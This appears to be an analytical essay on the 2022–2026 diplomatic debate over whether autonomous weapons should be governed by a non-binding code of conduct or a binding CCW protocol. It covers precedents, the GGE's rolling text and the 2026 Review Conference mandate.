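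Enforcement is another weakness of a non-binding text. Acheson argued that the most heavily militarized countries would not restrain themselves without the pressure of international law. The American statement of 2020 points to domestic pressure instead, since an army's own courts can hold commanders to the procedures it adopts for using a weapon. That can be effective in a country with independent military prosecutors, but it gives a foreign government no claim when nobody prosecutes. A treaty like the draft Protocol VI would add legal responsibility and compulsory reports, but no outside means of finding out what an army did.

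Human Rights Watch also fears that a code would make the weapons more acceptable. In its *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* (2021), Gerry Simpson told delegates that codes and compendiums "will only pave the way for widespread development and use". Panama thought the phrase "good practices" itself implied that the weapons had benefits.

A related fear is that talks on a code reduce the pressure to negotiate a treaty. Portugal's 2021 proposal for a compendium of existing law gives this some support. Portugal offered it without prejudice to a treaty, but several opponents of a treaty took it up as the way forward, and the Philippines called it a "distraction". Human Rights Watch (2022) puts more of the blame on the CCW itself, which has no deadlines and lets a few states block what most states want. That seems the better explanation. Support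 for a treaty has grown since the United States proposed its code, so the code has not visibly reduced it, and the treaty's opponents could have vetoed negotiations without offering an alternative.

A code is hardest to adapt to the objection about weapons aimed at people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 185 organizations in 2021, and the ICRC both want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target human beings. The ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, told the Review Conference that states should also prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and strictly regulate the rest. Supporters of the ban argue that a machine that selects people from sensor data treats them as data points, and that flawed data could lead it to select members of some groups more often than others.

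Since IHL allows attacks on enemy soldiers, a text that only explains IHL cannot ban autonomous weapons that target people. States could still pledge in a code not to build such weapons, but any state could withdraw its pledge if its policy changed, and the American-led text contains no such pledge. A treaty might not include the ban either. Bruun lists France, the Netherlands and Switzerland among the states that questioned whether limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects was legally feasible, and a treaty negotiated by consensus would need their agreement.

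### The European two-tier proposal

France supported the American-led code in April 2022, but it also wanted some weapons outlawed. On 9 August 2022 it joined Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a *Working paper* (2022) that proposed outlawing one group of lethal autonomous weapons systems and regulating the others. The paper offered a structure for the Group of Governmental Experts' recommendations and left the details for later.

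States would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The seven states already regarded such weapons as unlawful. The word "completely" makes the category very small, and few generals would want a weapon that nobody controlled. The United Kingdom, which opposed new binding rules, wrote in 2024 that no state should develop weapons without appropriate human involvement. The ban would therefore have been easy to accept, but it would probably have led armies to drop few of the weapons they planned.

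The conditions for other autonomous weapons would matter more. Commanders and operators would have to understand a system well enough to predict what it would do and explain afterwards what it had done. They would limit its targets and the area and duration of its mission. The paper also repeated the 2021 Franco-German conditions on mission changes, communication links and deactivation, "unless technically not feasible". States would also investigate credible allegations of violations and, where possible, review the system's performance after use.

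The munition that searches farmland for troop carriers would belong to the regulated group, because a commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the time. Under the European proposal, the state would commit to limiting the area and duration of the munition's search, while *Principles and Good Practices* only recommends these limits. A manufacturer that left out the radio link would presumably argue that one was not feasible on such a small munition, and the paper does not define "feasible".

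The seven states did not specify the legal form. They called for a "normative and operational framework" and for measures at national level, which the parties could have put into either a protocol or a declaration. Switzerland supported a similar division but wanted its rules to be legally binding, to give them the authority it believed they deserved. Leaving the form open allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to discuss the same substance and postponed the question on which they disagreed most.

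### Whether non-binding texts change what states do

Governments have tried non-binding texts on related subjects, with mixed results. The closest precedent comes from the CCW itself. In November 2006 its Third Review Conference failed to agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, which diplomats call "mines other than anti-personnel mines", or MOTAPM. About two dozen states, led by the United States, declared instead that outside marked areas they would use only detectable anti-vehicle mines that would destroy or neutralize themselves. Germany's separate one-page *Declaration on MOTAPM* (2006) is dated 16 November.

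The American-led declaration created no reporting system or regular meetings. It probably did not change American practice either, because the Bush administration had already announced in 2004 that the United States would stop using long-lived mines of every kind after 2010. Nor did it lead to a protocol. In its *Working Paper* (2024), Germany was still asking the CCW to put anti-vehicle mines on its agenda, and regretted that Russia and a few other members had blocked discussions. The case shows that a declaration among willing states can leave the positions of unwilling states unchanged. It is not evidence that the declaration reduced pressure for a protocol, because the vetoes are enough to explain the deadlock.

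The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas has more supporters and better follow-up. Ireland led the negotiations outside the CCW, and states endorsed the declaration in Dublin that November. They agreed to restrict or refrain from using such weapons in towns, "as appropriate", when they expected harm to civilians. The United States, the United Kingdom and France joined. Germany reported that by November 2024, 87 states had endorsed the declaration and a first follow-up meeting had taken place in Oslo, with another planned in Costa Rica.

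There is little evidence that the 2022 Dublin declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas has changed military practice. In August 2022, three months before the Dublin conference, the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, so later American improvements may result more from that plan than from the declaration. Russia and Israel did not endorse the text in Dublin, and their forces have since fired heavy explosive weapons into Ukrainian cities and Gaza.

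The best evidence for a non-binding text comes from the Montreux Document on private military and security companies, which the United Kingdom cited as a model for its manual. Switzerland and the ICRC initiated it, and seventeen states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, completed it in 2008. More than fifty states now support it. One part sets out existing law, and the other lists good practices for governments that hire, host or license the companies. Since 2014, its supporters have met in a forum chaired by Switzerland and the ICRC.

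Some governments turned these practices into requirements. A Swiss law of 2013 requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to join an international code of conduct, which the industry developed with governments and campaigners after the Montreux Document. The US Department of Defense made its security contractors meet a management standard based on both texts. The United States had other reasons to act, since guards from the American company Blackwater had killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007, but the texts gave officials something specific to put into contracts. The Montreux Document did not restrain governments that never joined it, such as Russia, for which the Wagner Group fought in Ukraine and Syria.

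Defence ministries also buy weapons from companies, and could similarly write a code on autonomous weapons into their specifications. The comparison is weaker once a weapon is in service, because a government would then have to supervise its own army. Under the Montreux Document it mostly supervises contractors, who can lose business if they misbehave.

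## What became of the proposals, 2022 to 2026

France and Australia thought the CCW's parties could adopt a code of good practice in 2022. But Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and when the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met in Geneva in early March, Russia blocked formal work in a procedural dispute. Delegations spent the session in informal talks, which cannot produce a decision. *Principles and Good Practices*, which six sponsors tabled that month, could therefore win approval only at the five-day session in July.

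The July session adopted neither their text nor the draft Protocol VI from mostly Latin American states. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's report listed proposals ranging from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, and recommended that the group continue its work.

The GGE lost half its formal time that year to Russian obstruction, but both proposals would probably have failed anyway. Russia opposed new norms of any kind, and treaty supporters such as Austria and Palestine did not want a code to come before a treaty. Russia and the United States opposed the draft protocol. Making a text non-binding removed some opponents but added others, and under the consensus rule any one state could block it.

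Governments that would not adopt the American-led *Principles and Good Practices* as a code accepted some of its content in a GGE report that committed them to less. In May 2023 the GGE agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. *Principles and Good Practices* had recommended almost the same limits.

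### Draft articles and a declaration outside the CCW

The six sponsors, joined by Poland, tried again in 2023 with "Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems", whose subtitle referred to "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" on the basis of international humanitarian law (IHL). The form changed more than the substance. The sponsors now put prohibitions first, which brought them closer to the two-tier approach that seven European states had proposed in 2022. But they still derived the prohibitions from existing law, and they kept earlier prohibitions such as the ban on designing weapons to attack civilians.

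The text was in articles, as treaties normally are, and its wording would have suited a protocol or a declaration equally well. The United States did not intend it to become a protocol, at least not yet. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) in March that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument, because states still had basic disagreements.

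The next version had ten sponsors, after Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles appear again in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and UNODA lists Czechia among that year's sponsors. All ten sponsors in 2024 were allies of the United States. Russia, China, India and Israel did not sponsor the 2024 version, although the need to include the main military powers was one of the chief arguments for a non-binding text.

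The United States had more success outside the CCW, where no state could veto its proposal. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. According to Breaking Defense, this was a set of non-binding practices and principles, drawn from Pentagon policies, for all military uses of AI. It is therefore much broader than the CCW talks and less specific about weapons that select their own targets. For instance, states that endorse it undertake to test their systems rigorously and to keep the ability to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

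By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia, China and India had not. Its sponsors revised it within nine months, which supports the argument that a non-binding text is quick to write and easy to change. But one of their changes removed a passage on human control over nuclear weapons, so this flexibility can also weaken a text.

The declaration does not appear to have displaced work on a treaty. Austria endorsed it and, in the same autumn, led the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States did not think the declaration made a CCW text unnecessary, since it was still asking for a non-binding one in November 2026.

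### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties stopped arguing about what form a result should take and asked the GGE to work on its content. The group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", whatever the instrument's legal nature. The mandate, reprinted in CCW (2025), gave the group ten days of meetings a year and required it to report to the Seventh Review Conference, but preferably to finish before the end of 2025. This was the GGE's first three-year mandate, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the extra time allowed the group to focus on "a tangible outcome".

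Both camps could read the mandate as progress. Treaty supporters saw it as the beginning of a protocol. The United States wrote in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that the mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument", though it did not mean a binding one.

In den Bosch introduced the rolling text at the second session of 2024, combining proposals from states with the group's earlier work. Delegations could now negotiate the wording without first deciding whether it would be legally binding. The preamble to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could withdraw its agreement to a paragraph at any time before there was consensus on the whole text.

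In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states that considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and were ready to start them within the CCW. When the group submitted the statement as a working paper to the CCW (2025), the observers Kiribati and Thailand associated themselves with it. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported using the text as a basis for negotiations. This is the best evidence that a document with no legal force can help states move towards a treaty. Support grew while the text became more detailed, and treaty supporters no longer had to start from a draft of their own.

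### The report of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report's elements include a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems, a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risks during a system's life cycle. The report also covers responsibility and accountability. The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how work should continue.

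Reaching that outcome required large cuts to the text. On the last day of the session, two diplomatic sources said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months towards something like guidelines, which Russia, India and Türkiye also preferred. The United States had formally asked at least six governments for support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted an agreement.

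The following week, at the preparatory meeting transcribed by the United Nations, Brazil said the final version of the report had dropped the references to reliability, predictability and traceability that appeared in all previous versions. Brazil also said it had diluted the prohibitions and failed to acknowledge that existing law bans weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. On that last point the report appears weaker than the American-led paper of 2022, under which states were to develop weapons whose effects users could anticipate and control. Some of the idea survived. In den Bosch told the same meeting that users must be able to understand a system's anticipated effects.

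The report is the strongest example of a non-binding text gaining consensus where a treaty could not. But it is not a code of conduct, because no state promised in it to follow the practices it describes. Governments accepted it for incompatible reasons. Switzerland saw it as a starting point for a legally binding instrument, while Türkiye joined the consensus but repeated its position that the group's work should be neither a step towards such an instrument nor a basis for one. If the report had been labelled a final result or a draft protocol, one side or the other would presumably have blocked it.

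India came closest to proposing that states treat the elements as a code of conduct. It wanted a new mandate for states to discuss how they were applying the elements and the eleven guiding principles of 2019 at home, and to exchange best practices. India said that the elements "build upon and concretize" those principles. Both texts were non-binding, and India did not want them to lead to a treaty.

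### Rival plans for the next mandate

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore set out the options in a joint working paper before the preparatory meeting. Brazil declared one of them, merely continuing the discussions, unacceptable. Panama was interested in another, a conference convened by a majority under Article 8. It also proposed cutting the GGE's meetings to five days a year if the group was only going to repeat itself.

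France, Germany and the United Kingdom were more cautious, and none of them called for a protocol at that meeting. France said that the new mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but it recognized that others disagreed and said it would work for whatever could win consensus. It also wanted experts to discuss subjects missing from the report, such as legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Germany wanted work on a "meaningful instrument" but did not specify its legal form. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that would "command broad support" and preserve the September consensus.

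*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan proposed by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. It provided for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. The plan contained no prohibitions of its own. Negotiators would build on the elements agreed in September, a use of the report that Türkiye had ruled out.

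On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, released a compromise draft with a slower timetable. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the compromise also aimed for a draft protocol but allowed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

The United States answered with a working paper on 4 November. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States proposed that the GGE spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. It repeated its argument about speed and added that non-binding rules would avoid creating separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified a treaty. In its view, nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate or needed new prohibitions.

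The argument about speed does not fit the proposed timetable. The CCW's last two protocols each took about three years from adoption to entry into force, so a protocol adopted in 2028 could be in force by 2031, about when the American process would have produced its non-binding text. The treaty timetable was optimistic, since it depended on the United States and Russia letting negotiations succeed. The argument about separate regimes is sounder, because a protocol would leave states that stayed out under different obligations from those that joined. A non-binding text would avoid that difference, but only because it would add no obligations for any state.

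### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners and diplomats used several figures in 2026 to show how isolated the opponents were. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 130 | States that have at some point voiced support for a legally binding instrument |
| 98 | States supporting a legally binding instrument at the midpoint of the November 2026 conference |
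| 163 | Votes in a General Assembly committee for negotiating "an instrument", with no legal form specified |
| Over 70 | States that accept the GGE's elements as a basis for negotiations |

Campaigners recorded 130 countries as having "expressed their support" for a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). This is a running total and does not show whether a government would accept any particular draft. It must include some states outside the CCW, because the convention has only 128 parties and some of those oppose a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, put the number of opponents worldwide at about a dozen.

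Stop Killer Robots published the lower figure during the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This count probably covers only governments that made their support known at the conference, so the gap of 32 does not mean that governments had changed their minds. It also makes the lower count a better guide to the balance of opinion at the conference.

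On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained. This is the highest figure for support, but it is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because guidelines are also an instrument and a government that wanted only guidelines could vote in favour.

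The resolutions have nevertheless become more demanding. In 2023, 164 states backed a text that mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, opposed the 2025 one.

### The Seventh Review Conference

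The conference was due to open on 16 November, and for a while it was unclear whether it would discuss autonomous weapons. Russia objected to the European Union using its speaking time as an observer to condemn the war in Ukraine. It wanted observers to speak only in a slot at the end of the day, which would be stopped if any party complained. Two annual meetings on existing protocols had ended the week before without adopting their agendas, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The United States and the United Kingdom criticized the Russian conditions. Russia then blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday too. No legal obligation was at stake in these disputes, so making a text non-binding does not protect it from a determined veto.

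When the substantive talks began, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline instead. The decisive bargaining took place in private. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the pro-treaty group Lex International, reconstructed how the wording changed.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Draft of 23 October | Negotiate a protocol |
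| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
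| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Treaty supporters made their largest concession before the last two rows, when they gave up the presumption of a protocol. That left the mandate without a promise of a treaty, but the parties still disagreed about how firmly to commit themselves to any result. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The word "elaborate" lets a government help draft a text without conceding that it is negotiating.

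Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they sought. This is largely right about Russia, which wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, but less accurate about the United States, which asked for five years and a guarantee that the result would be non-binding, and got two years and no guarantee. The American plan, like the treaty plan, failed to win consensus. Treaty supporters also have a veto, and they had little reason to accept a mandate that ruled out their goal in advance.

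Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but told reporters the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Some critics want to move the talks out of the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross had urged Norway to prepare a parallel process like the one that produced the 1997 landmine ban. South Africa, which supports a treaty, wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere.

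Under the new mandate, the parties are to draw up an instrument by 2028, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. The parties have not decided whether the instrument will contain any prohibitions, or whether it will be a protocol, a declaration or a mixture of the two. Turning it into a protocol would take another decision by consensus, which Russia or the United States could block, just as Austria or Brazil could block a code of conduct.
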